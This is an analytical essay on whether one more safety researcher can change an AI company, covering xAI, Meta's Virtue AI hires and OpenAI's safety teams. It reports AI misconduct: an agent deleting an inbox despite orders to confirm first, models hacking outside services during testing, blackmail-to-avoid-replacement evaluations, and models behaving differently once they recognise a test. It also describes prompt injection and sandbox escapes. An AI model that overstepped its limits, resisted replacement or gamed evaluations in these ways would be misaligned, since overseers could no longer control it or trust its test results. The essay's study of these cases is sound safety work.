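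One more engineer could most plausibly have added a narrow filter for images that appeared to show children. These were less than 1% of the total, so blocking them would have had little effect on the usage figures that management cared about, and the company says it doesn't want such images. Such a filter is close to the low-effort, unobtrusive safeguard that Shlegeris imagines a small team installing. If it had caught 90% of these images, it would have stopped about 20,700 in 11 days. Even if the engineer had only a 10% chance of getting it approved before the launch, the expected benefit would have been about 2,070 fewer images.

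That 10% is invented, and the real chance may have been much lower. A filter can't always distinguish a teenager from a young adult, so it would have blocked some pictures that management wanted to allow. Virginia's attorney general says that xAI's published instructions told Grok that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean a person is underage. If so, the company had already considered the uncertain cases and decided to be permissive. The existing staff might also have been able to build the filter but lacked permission, which hiring a fourth person wouldn't have changed.

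A fourth member would have had the least influence over the decision to launch a tool that sexualises adults. The remaining 99% of the images came from a product that the company promoted as more permissive than its competitors'. To change that, the new member would have had to persuade Musk or someone close to him. Kim says he was about to present the case for safety to the company's leaders when Ba fired him.

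Nobody knows how xAI would have behaved with no safety staff. It might have released Grok without filters for biological weapons, or its engineers and outside advisers might have built similar filters a few months later. The image scandal might have happened in the same way. xAI also had an owner who closely directed the product and wanted it to be provocative, so its history can't show how much of the failure was due to the safety team's small size. A company with equally few safety staff but more sympathetic leaders might have responded to the same warnings by building a filter before the launch.

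## What happened when Meta hired senior safety researchers?

In June 2026 Meta tried to strengthen its safety staff more ambitiously than xAI had, hiring the three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, and part of their team. The newcomers had strong academic reputations, experience testing other companies' AI systems, and colleagues they already knew. Meta was letting them go by early October.

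### Safety staff at Meta before the hires

Meta had already disbanded a broadly similar team in 2022. The Responsible Innovation team considered the possible downsides of the company's products, and a Meta vice-president had praised it only a year earlier (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*).

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved the company's AI businesses and projects into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that he appointed Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, to the new post of chief AI officer. Summer Yue, Scale AI's vice-president of research, soon followed Wang to Meta to work on alignment and safety. According to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025), Yue had also spent nearly six years in research at Google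 DeepMind. Meta therefore had an experienced researcher working on alignment who already knew the head of its AI division, but McAleese counted only five people in the alignment and safety group that September.

The next month, Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) quotes Wang's explanation that in a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Safety staff often depend on such conversations to find out about a project and object to it, though the cuts weren't aimed at them in particular. Meta also automated parts of its risk and privacy review and cut more than 100 compliance jobs, according to the news summary *Meta Cuts About 600 AI Roles, Automates Compliance*.

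Yue was still at Meta in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) gave her title as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". She had recently attracted a lot of attention by describing how OpenClaw, an AI agent, began deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

Nikolaidis, a tech lead at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, also describes working on safety evaluations and ways to supervise AI systems, and had helped build tools such as LlamaFirewall and LlamaGuard, which other developers have widely adopted. Nikolaidis also worked on monitoring for Muse Spark, a language model that Meta launched in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and gives the evidence behind the decision to launch. Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable, and concluded that the model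 couldn't act on its own well enough to pose a loss-of-control risk.

Meta already had at least two groups doing relevant work when it approached Virtue AI, and it had tested its newest model for catastrophic risks.

### The Virtue AI hires

Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* broke the news on 25 June 2026 that Virtue AI's co-founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, were joining Meta's Superintelligence Labs with other members of their team. Virtue AI sold software that attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses, blocks dangerous behaviour while the system is running, and helps the customer track risks. An internal Meta post described keeping AI products safe, reliable and trustworthy as "foundational". Meta didn't disclose the terms of the deal.

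Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who ran Meta's fundamental research lab, FAIR. Both managers were senior, so the founders started much closer to the top of the company than ordinary recruits would, but they were split between two parts of the organisation. Song's job may also have extended well beyond safety. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, describes Song as Meta's new vice-president of AI research, with an interest in making agents "economically valuable".

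The Chinese technology site Leiphone gave the fullest account of why the team accepted, in *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"). It reported that Meta had already been using the start-up's products for some time as a customer, and that other companies were also interested in acquiring the team. Li seriously considered Meta because of its plan for personal agents, which can read someone's email, run commands and change files. A mistake by such an agent may do more damage than a chatbot's bad answer, for example by deleting a database.

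Before deciding, the team discussed whether they would keep their freedom to do research, whether they could stay together, and what they owed their existing customers. Their main question was whether they could influence Meta's core systems or would be limited to peripheral work. These are the right questions for a candidate to ask a thinly staffed company. The team was unusually well placed to judge the answers because they had worked with Meta as a supplier, but the job still lasted about three months.

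Meta ended the arrangement on 2 October, 99 days after the Axios report. Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying that it "didn't work out as planned". Stone blamed clashing work styles and said that Superintelligence Labs remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. Li, Song and Koyejo don't appear to have given their own accounts publicly, so the only explanation comes from the company that dismissed them. It is also unclear how many people from the wider team Meta had hired.

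### Who made "Hatch" safe?

While the Virtue AI team was at Meta, the company was preparing its most ambitious agent for release. The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* described "an extensive effort" to make the agent safe. Hatch was Meta's internal name for Muse, the personal agent that it launched on 8 September. (Muse Spark, despite the similar name, is a language model.)

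Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains the design. Sheasha, a vice-president at Superintelligence Labs, writes that the team assumed that Muse would make mistakes and that attackers would try to control it through the data it reads. For example, someone might hide instructions in an email and hope that the agent obeys them, an attack known as prompt injection. The designers therefore put several barriers around the agent:

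- Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to be sealed off from everyone else's.
- Within that machine, the agent works in a separate compartment and never sees the user's real passwords or access keys.
- Other models check what goes into and comes out of the main model, looking for prompt injection and more serious dangers.
- A program called Sentinel controls every contact with the outside world, and the agent can't override it.

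These barriers don't depend on the agent following instructions, which OpenClaw failed to do for Yue. Meta's staff had also used Muse since early 2026, tried to attack it, and invited outside researchers to report flaws for a reward. At launch, Meta opened the reward program to everyone, with payments of up to $300,000.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that engineers found several ways to break out of the virtual machines. According to a source at Meta and internal documents, at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user access sensitive company databases. The problem was serious enough to reach Zuckerberg. From 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, infrastructure and security teams worked nights and weekends to fix the flaws and limit which of Meta's systems the agents could contact.

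Koebler's source thought that managers wanted fixes that wouldn't delay the launch, and called the results "half-baked". The source also said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. Koebler notes that a rush to fix security problems before a big launch isn't unusual. The people who found the flaws could evidently get engineers' time and the chief executive's attention but, if the source is right, couldn't get the launch delayed.

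An internal post by three engineering executives credited this work to a push across several teams. The Virtue AI researchers specialised in testing agents and were at Meta for the last eleven weeks before the launch, so they may have contributed, but no public source connects them to it. Meta had been using Muse for months when they arrived, so they probably came too late to choose its basic design.

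The Virtue AI team was also at Meta in August, when the company disclosed that one of its models had gained access to the internet during testing and hacked an outside organisation. Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). The incident would have given any safety team a strong argument for stricter testing. Whether the Virtue AI team made that argument, and how Meta's managers responded, isn't public.

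### Problems after the launch

Muse had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees reported alarming behaviour. One employee, who used Muse to check fishing weather and tides, received two bank balances although he had never given it banking information. Others got messages about childcare requests or product orders they hadn't made. Some employees feared that Muse was mixing up people's accounts.

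The posts don't establish that the bank balances were real. Muse has made up information about purchases, and an invented balance would look much the same to the person who received it. If the balances were real, private data had got past the barriers between users, which would be far worse.

Another complaint has a clearer cause. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though the employee didn't recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague discovered that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read notifications, which can include the text of private messages, so it could do this without breaking out of a virtual machine. Someone at Meta had chosen that default. Changing it would have been technically easy but would have made the agent less useful to people who never open the settings.

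The Virtue AI team's departure shouldn't be blamed for these problems. If the notification setting dates from the launch, Meta chose it while the team still worked there. A safety researcher considering Meta would like to know whether the team objected and was overruled, which would mean that senior staff lacked influence, or never saw the setting, which would mean that they lacked information.

### Why did the arrangement end?

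Stone's explanation could well be true. People who have run their own company, and before that their own research groups, may dislike working for managers at a very large company. Meta may equally have found them slow or difficult. Such a clash would be weak evidence about Meta's attitude to safety, and a candidate who is used to large companies could reasonably discount it.

But "work styles" could also be a convenient phrase for a disagreement about substance. In Leiphone's article, Li argues that developers should stop treating safety as a final check before release and make it part of product design, permissions and monitoring from the start. Koebler's source describes almost the opposite in the weeks before the Muse launch, with security staff rushing to meet a deadline that others had set. Less than a month later, the team was leaving. The timing is suggestive, but no public evidence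 shows that Li or anyone else from Virtue AI argued with management about the launch.

According to Jeon's Korean-language report on the dismissals (2026), Zuckerberg has argued that developers should set their own pace, without outside regulation. He could hold that view and still want a strong internal safety team, since a company that regulates itself needs people to do it.

The exit may also have had little to do with safety. Meta's AI division had been through repeated upheaval, and executives in other fields left quickly too. Emily Dalton Smith, who had been at Meta since 2015, took charge of an overhaul of its internal AI tools in April 2026 and was leaving by June, according to The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months*. If people in all kinds of senior AI jobs at Meta often leave within months, the Virtue AI case suggests that Meta is an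 unstable employer rather than one particularly hostile to safety. That instability would still be a problem for safety staff, who need time to become useful.

Finally, Meta may have decided that it didn't need the team. Its staff had already built tools for some of the same purposes as Virtue AI's products, and two groups with overlapping jobs can easily get in each other's way. This is speculation, but it fits Stone's assurance that the work was continuing without the team.

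These explanations make it unlikely that the team failed because its members were too junior or too isolated. They had well-known leaders, colleagues they already knew and direct access to executives, but the team still lasted less than four months. An ordinary recruit may be safer, because someone who joins Yue's or Nikolaidis's group takes a normal job under a manager who has already lasted at Meta, rather than arriving as part of a high-profile deal that executives expect to produce quick results.

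### What would have happened without the hires?

The case for joining a thinly staffed company is weaker if the work would get done anyway, and at Meta it may well have been. Meta was already a customer of Virtue AI, so it could have kept buying the start-up's software and advice if the team had declined to join. As employees, the researchers stood to gain access to unreleased products and a chance to shape them. The move's added value at Meta is what they could achieve with that access beyond what they could have achieved as suppliers.

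The move may also have reduced safety work at other organizations. Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute, NIST. A supplier can improve safety at many companies, while an employee mostly improves it at one. If joining Meta left the founders less time for other customers, the net effect of the hires could have been negative even if they did useful work there.

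An early exit loses less output when the candidate has good alternatives. In the worked example from the replaceability argument, a candidate would produce 50 units at the small team. If that takes two years of steady work, a candidate who leaves after 14 weeks produces only about 7. A one-in-four chance of leaving then lowers the expected output from 50 to about 39. But if the candidate can spend the remaining 90 weeks in another job where they would produce 40 units over two years, they produce about 35 more after leaving, and the expected total rises to about 48.

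Experienced researchers like Li, Song and Koyejo can probably find such a job, so the risk of dismissal shouldn't weigh heavily in their decision. A recent graduate may have a harder time, particularly if they spent most of the 14 weeks learning how Meta's systems work.

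## Which does a lone researcher need most: colleagues, seniority or leadership support?

The Virtue AI team joined Meta in senior posts, alongside colleagues they already knew, and lasted about three months. Someone who takes an ordinary safety job at a thinly staffed company may start with neither advantage. Colleagues help with the work, check it for mistakes and back each other up in arguments. Seniority gets a person into meetings where managers make decisions. Leadership support provides computing power, information and permission to act. Where managers care little about safety, leadership support is probably the most valuable of the three, because colleagues and seniority mostly help people ask for things that managers can still refuse.

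### What difference does one ally make?

Psychologists have measured how hard it is to be the only person disagreeing with a group. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes asking groups of seven to nine male students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working with the experimenter, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The 123 real subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, whereas people who do this task on their own make mistakes less than 1% of the time.

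Asch then gave some subjects an ally who answered truthfully, and their errors fell to about 9%, a quarter of the previous rate. In another version, the lone dissenter gave an answer even more wrong than the majority's, and errors still fell to 9%. The subjects apparently needed somebody to break the group's unanimity more than they needed somebody to agree with them. A safety researcher who objects to a product launch might therefore be helped by a lawyer who objects for a different reason.

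Subjects also conformed more after losing an ally. When the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, subjects went on to conform about as often as those who had never had an ally. When the ally instead left the room, supposedly to see the dean, conformity rose less sharply.

Asch's basic result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. Subjects also conformed 38% of the time when the group gave opinions on political questions, which have no obviously correct answer. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* points out that Asch's subjects told the truth about two-thirds of the time even when everyone else in the room contradicted them.

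This is harder to apply to an AI company, because Asch's subjects could see the right answer, while a researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous is often unsure. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment with 90 participants in which a cash prize for accuracy made people conform less on an easy task but more on a difficult one. This suggests high stakes won't necessarily make an uncertain researcher more willing to disagree. On the other hand, Asch's subjects were students caught by surprise, whereas a company hires safety staff partly to raise objections.

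The experiments also measured only whether the subject spoke honestly, not whether the majority listened. A second safety employee may make the first much more willing to object, but the company can still launch the product on schedule. And since one ally removed three-quarters of the errors, a third or fourth person can't add nearly as much to that willingness. At xAI, which had two or three safety staff in 2025, a new recruit would already have had allies.

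### How large must a minority be to change a group's habits?

Changing what the majority does seems to take far more people. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw the same picture of a face and each chose a name for it. They earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then introduced a "committed minority" of people instructed to keep using a different name whatever the others did.

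The minority failed in the five groups where it made up less than 25%. The largest of these minorities was 21%, and on average 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. Most of the others switched in the five groups where the minority was between 25 and 31%. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal threshold, and their model gives different figures depending on how many past rounds people remember. But no AI company's safety staff are close to 25% of its workforce. In Olson's count, they made up about 3.4% of the workforce at four companies. A company of 1,000 with that share would have 34 safety staff, who would have to win over another 216 colleagues to reach 25%. One more hire would make almost no difference to the company's habits.

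However, some employees outside the safety teams also care about safety. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by former OpenAI safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. That is about twice the number of safety staff in Mentat's figures, and between 5% and 9% of the company, depending on how far OpenAI has got with its plan to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000.

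In Research Live's *Tip the balance*, Centola applies the result to workplaces, suggesting that a few more people could be enough to eliminate sexism from an office's culture. Safety at an AI company is a harder case. Participants in the experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another except to match their partners, but a product manager with a launch date has a strong reason to prefer fewer tests. The participants also had equal power, while a chief executive can change a company's habits with one instruction, or forbid a change that most employees want.

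The threshold might be more relevant to small groups within a company. Two people are 25% of an eight-person committee that reviews launches. The experiment didn't include groups that small, and a committee may defer to its chair. But a lone researcher probably has a better chance of changing one team's routine than the whole company's culture.

### The rise and fall of OpenAI's Superalignment team

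OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that seniority does not make up for small numbers. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

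For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Two years later, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

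Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. A share of 1 to 2% is at most a tenth of the promised amount if the promise meant 20% a year, and between a fifth and two-fifths if it meant 5%. OpenAI later said that the computing power had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original announcement did mention that many teams would contribute, but it introduced the promise together with the new team.

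In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its computing power. Five of them said the team's problems got worse after he lost that influence. Another said the team had struggled for computing power from the start, even while a co-founder led it.

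Both accounts could be true. A co-founder may have got the team more than it would otherwise have had, but far less than the company had promised. His influence depended on his relationship with Altman and disappeared within days of that relationship breaking down. An ordinary recruit at xAI or Meta is unlikely to have as much influence.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The team had published one well-known experiment, in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. In his last message to colleagues, which Goldman (2024) quotes, Leike said he was counting on them to "ship"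 the cultural change that OpenAI needed.

### What has happened to safety staff at OpenAI since then?

Safety work continued at OpenAI after the company disbanded its Superalignment team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had counted the departures from OpenAI's AGI safety staff, said in August 2024 that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. In Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He still thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, but wished he had left sooner.

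OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. When it broke up the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, announced his departure. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

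These changes could help or harm safety work. When OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research department in 2024, Holmes defended the idea in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can find out about problems early, which matters a great deal for implementation work. But their manager has to balance safety against research progress, and there may be nobody above them whose only job is safety.

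Frequent reorganisation at OpenAI makes it hard for safety staff to keep the relationships that give them influence. This is a bigger difficulty than headcount, since the company probably has far more safety staff than it did in 2023. Someone who joins a company because one executive supports safety work should ask what would happen to the job if that executive left.

### Support that managers can't easily withdraw

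Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact, so talking to METR was part of his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR.

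Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case involved access to an executive's email, and she says she had asked the IT department to remove that access. OpenAI responds that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

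Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers' account or OpenAI's is accurate. If the researchers are right, they had capable colleagues, access to executives and what they took to be approval, and none of it protected them. If OpenAI is right, three experienced people misunderstood what they had permission to do. Either way, a researcher whose job involves people outside the company would be wise to get that permission in writing.

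Some other professions better protect people who may have to oppose the organisation they work for. European Union law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, and the officer deals with the regulator. For companies listed on American stock exchanges, a board committee hires and oversees the outside auditor, so the executives whose accounts the auditor checks don't have that power.

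These rules make it harder for management to punish a data protection officer for giving unwelcome advice, but they don't let the officer overrule management. It is hard to know how much safer the rules make a company, because careful managers are already more likely to give such staff real independence.

Safety staff at AI companies have a weaker version of this protection. California's transparency act forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to their managers or the authorities. That could help a researcher who discovers that a model can design a pathogen, but probably not one who shares too much with an outside evaluator or keeps objecting to a tool that makes sexualised pictures.

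Outside assessors may also help. In November 2026 OpenAI began to place staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing findings. At a company with two or three safety staff, a similar arrangement could give them knowledgeable allies who don't depend on the company's managers for promotion. Neither xAI nor Meta appears to have such an arrangement.

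A rough calculation shows why leadership support usually matters more than colleagues or seniority. Suppose a safeguard goes ahead only if the researcher speaks up, the right manager hears the objection and that manager approves the safeguard. Borrowing a figure from Asch, assume a lone researcher speaks up 63% of the time. If the right manager hears half of these objections and approves the safeguard in a tenth of those cases, the chance of success is 0.63 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 3%.

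- With an ally, the researcher speaks up 91% of the time, and the chance rises to about 4.5%.
- With enough seniority to reach the right manager every time, it rises to about 6%.
- With a manager who approves half of the requests, it rises to about 16%.

Apart from Asch's percentages, these figures are invented, and the result depends on which obstacle is worst. If managers already approved 90% of the requests they heard, better leadership support could add little, and seniority would help most. That may be closer to the position of a junior researcher at a large company with sympathetic leaders.

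### What can a junior researcher do alone?

Some useful work needs little more than access to a model and a manager who doesn't object. The letter from Korbak and colleagues gives several examples of what individual researchers worked on:

- Writing tests: Balesni worked on evaluations of alignment. Earlier, at Apollo Research, he was among the first people to notice that models were becoming aware of when someone was testing them.
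- Tracing defects: Korbak helped to look for the cause of a drop in "chain-of-thought monitorability", or how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
- Answering investigators: Korbak's work as METR's contact helped outsiders to reconstruct what had happened at Hugging Face. METR published a detailed report in late August.
- Bringing in methods: Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI and helped to lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

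These are the researchers' own descriptions, and none of the three was a beginner or worked alone. A recent graduate at a thinly staffed company would take longer and make more mistakes that nobody catches. But most of these tasks don't require anyone to delay a product, so a reluctant company might tolerate them.

Writing down a risk takes even less effort. A dated memo can help a later employee who has more influence, or a regulator who asks what the company knew. The dates of employees' warnings may matter in New Mexico's lawsuit against xAI, for instance. But a memo doesn't protect anybody until somebody acts on it, and the person who wrote it may never see any benefit.

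### Can one employee change a product?

In July 1985, six months before the Challenger disaster, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, wrote to his managers that a failure of the O-rings could be fatal. On the night before the launch, he and other engineers argued that the weather was too cold. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but after NASA officials objected, its managers conferred among themselves and reversed the recommendation. Boisjoly had evidence, expert colleagues and a place in the meeting, but his managers had the final say.

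Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, had slightly more success with an AI product. In late 2023 he tested the company's image generator in his spare time, though he didn't work on it, and found that it made violent and sexualised pictures. He urged Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the tool used. When he published an open letter about the problem, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down, and he did.

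In March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, and made the letters public. Within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that had produced the pictures. It didn't withdraw the tool, though he had asked it to, and some of the pictures he had complained about were still easy to make with other prompts.

Jones had no safety team behind him, no authority over the product and little help from management. He got a partial fix by taking the problem to outsiders, whose reaction mattered more to Microsoft than his internal reports did. Few employees would take that risk, and going outside the company would be harder for someone whose evidence came from an unreleased model. Jones was testing a product anyone could use, so he could demonstrate the problem without revealing much that was secret.

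## Does safety research published by one company make another company's models safer?

A lone safety researcher at xAI or Meta can use methods that larger teams have developed. But if those companies would adopt the methods without that researcher, a candidate could protect Grok's users by doing research at Anthropic, and would have less reason to join xAI.

Suppose an Anthropic researcher publishes a method that would prevent 10 units of harm at each of five companies. If Anthropic uses it and each of the other four adopts it with probability a, the method prevents 10 + 40a units on average. It prevents five times as much harm when all five companies use it (50 units) as when only Anthropic does (10 units), but a is hard to estimate.

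### How much do companies publish?

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Its author had a language model estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. They then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

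The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The author concluded that someone judging the companies only by their latest output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. But the 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and the count gives a short blog post the same weight as a long paper. One commenter pointed out that the analysis missed many safety posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. Another objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, while all three companies keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret.

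These flaws make the analysis a poor measure of how much effort each company puts into safety. For an engineer at xAI who wants to use other companies' safety research, the number of useful publications matters more than the share, and that number can grow while the share falls.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers from the same three companies between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving the human feedback used in training, 24% were about interpretability, and none were about controlling a model that might be misaligned.

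Safety methods also come from outside AI companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 on AI safety. Google DeepMind's staff appeared on 107 of these, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, which together make up at most about a tenth of the total. The count leaves out blog posts and reports, where companies publish much of their safety work. Even so, xAI would have plenty of published research to use if Anthropic published nothing.

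Companies may find less published research to borrow for problems that appear after a product's release, as the sexualised images on X did. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and found that companies' research increasingly concentrates on the stages before release.

### The spread of risk frameworks

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of AI risk frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first company framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more later made the same promise. By December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, including Meta and xAI. xAI published its finished version in August 2025, almost two years after Anthropic's.

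METR compared the frameworks on nine elements. Meta's framework has all nine. xAI's August version has six and lacks conditions for halting a model's development, a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, and a timetable for testing.

Governments deserve some of the credit for this spread, since they organised the Seoul promises and California later made frameworks compulsory. A company can also copy the format without understanding the problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called xAI's plan for misalignment "deeply confused" in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). xAI planned to measure how often a model lies or flatters, then train or instruct it to be more honest if necessary, but a model that schemed subtly could pass those tests.

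### The spread of filters

Anthropic published research in early 2025 on classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and a model's answers. In May it began using them to stop its most capable model from helping people make biological weapons. By August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also had filters for this purpose.

That is much faster than the spread of frameworks, but the companies weren't necessarily copying Anthropic, because their models were all becoming capable enough in biology to need such filters at about the same time. The quality of the filters seems to have varied. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that theirs were robust, while Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing. xAI hadn't explained what its filters did or how well they worked, and Grok didn't refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent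 sarin. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose.

xAI later became more open about its filters. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, includes the rate at which a filter missed restricted biology questions. In August 2026 xAI reported that Grok 4.6 had done better than any other model in an outside firm's test of refusing disguised biological hazards while still completing routine work. A company that starts late can evidently catch up, at least on one test. But xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) mentions extra filters only on "some deployment surfaces", whereas a year earlier the company had put its biology filters on all of its products.

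Companies don't publish everything they know about filters. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) omits the details of the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because disclosure would weaken them. Delaney and colleagues similarly say that publishing research on resisting attacks can help attackers, while interpretability research is relatively safe to publish. A company that wants the best filters may therefore have to hire someone who has built them.

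### The spread of safety tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both found that models trained to reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. xAI and Meta didn't take part, but they could still use the many tests that researchers publish.

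Meta is the best example of a company that may have made its model safer by using another company's test. In June 2025 Anthropic published Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model in a fictional company will use blackmail or cause other harm to avoid being replaced. In April 2026 Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 47.7 on this test, where lower is better. By July its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, had scored 1.1. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, the share of successful attacks fell from 11.9% to 0.7%.

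The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Apollo Research tested the first Muse Spark for Meta and found that the model recognised tests more often than any other Apollo had seen. Meta then found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly ones with publicly available materials. A model may behave well in a well-known blackmail scenario only because it recognises the scenario as a test.

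Meta also ran Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test on its competitors' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 0, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.6. Google DeepMind had far more safety staff than Meta's superintelligence group at the last count, and the test had been public for about a year. If Meta ran the test fairly, a large safety team does not guarantee that a company will fix a problem others have published.

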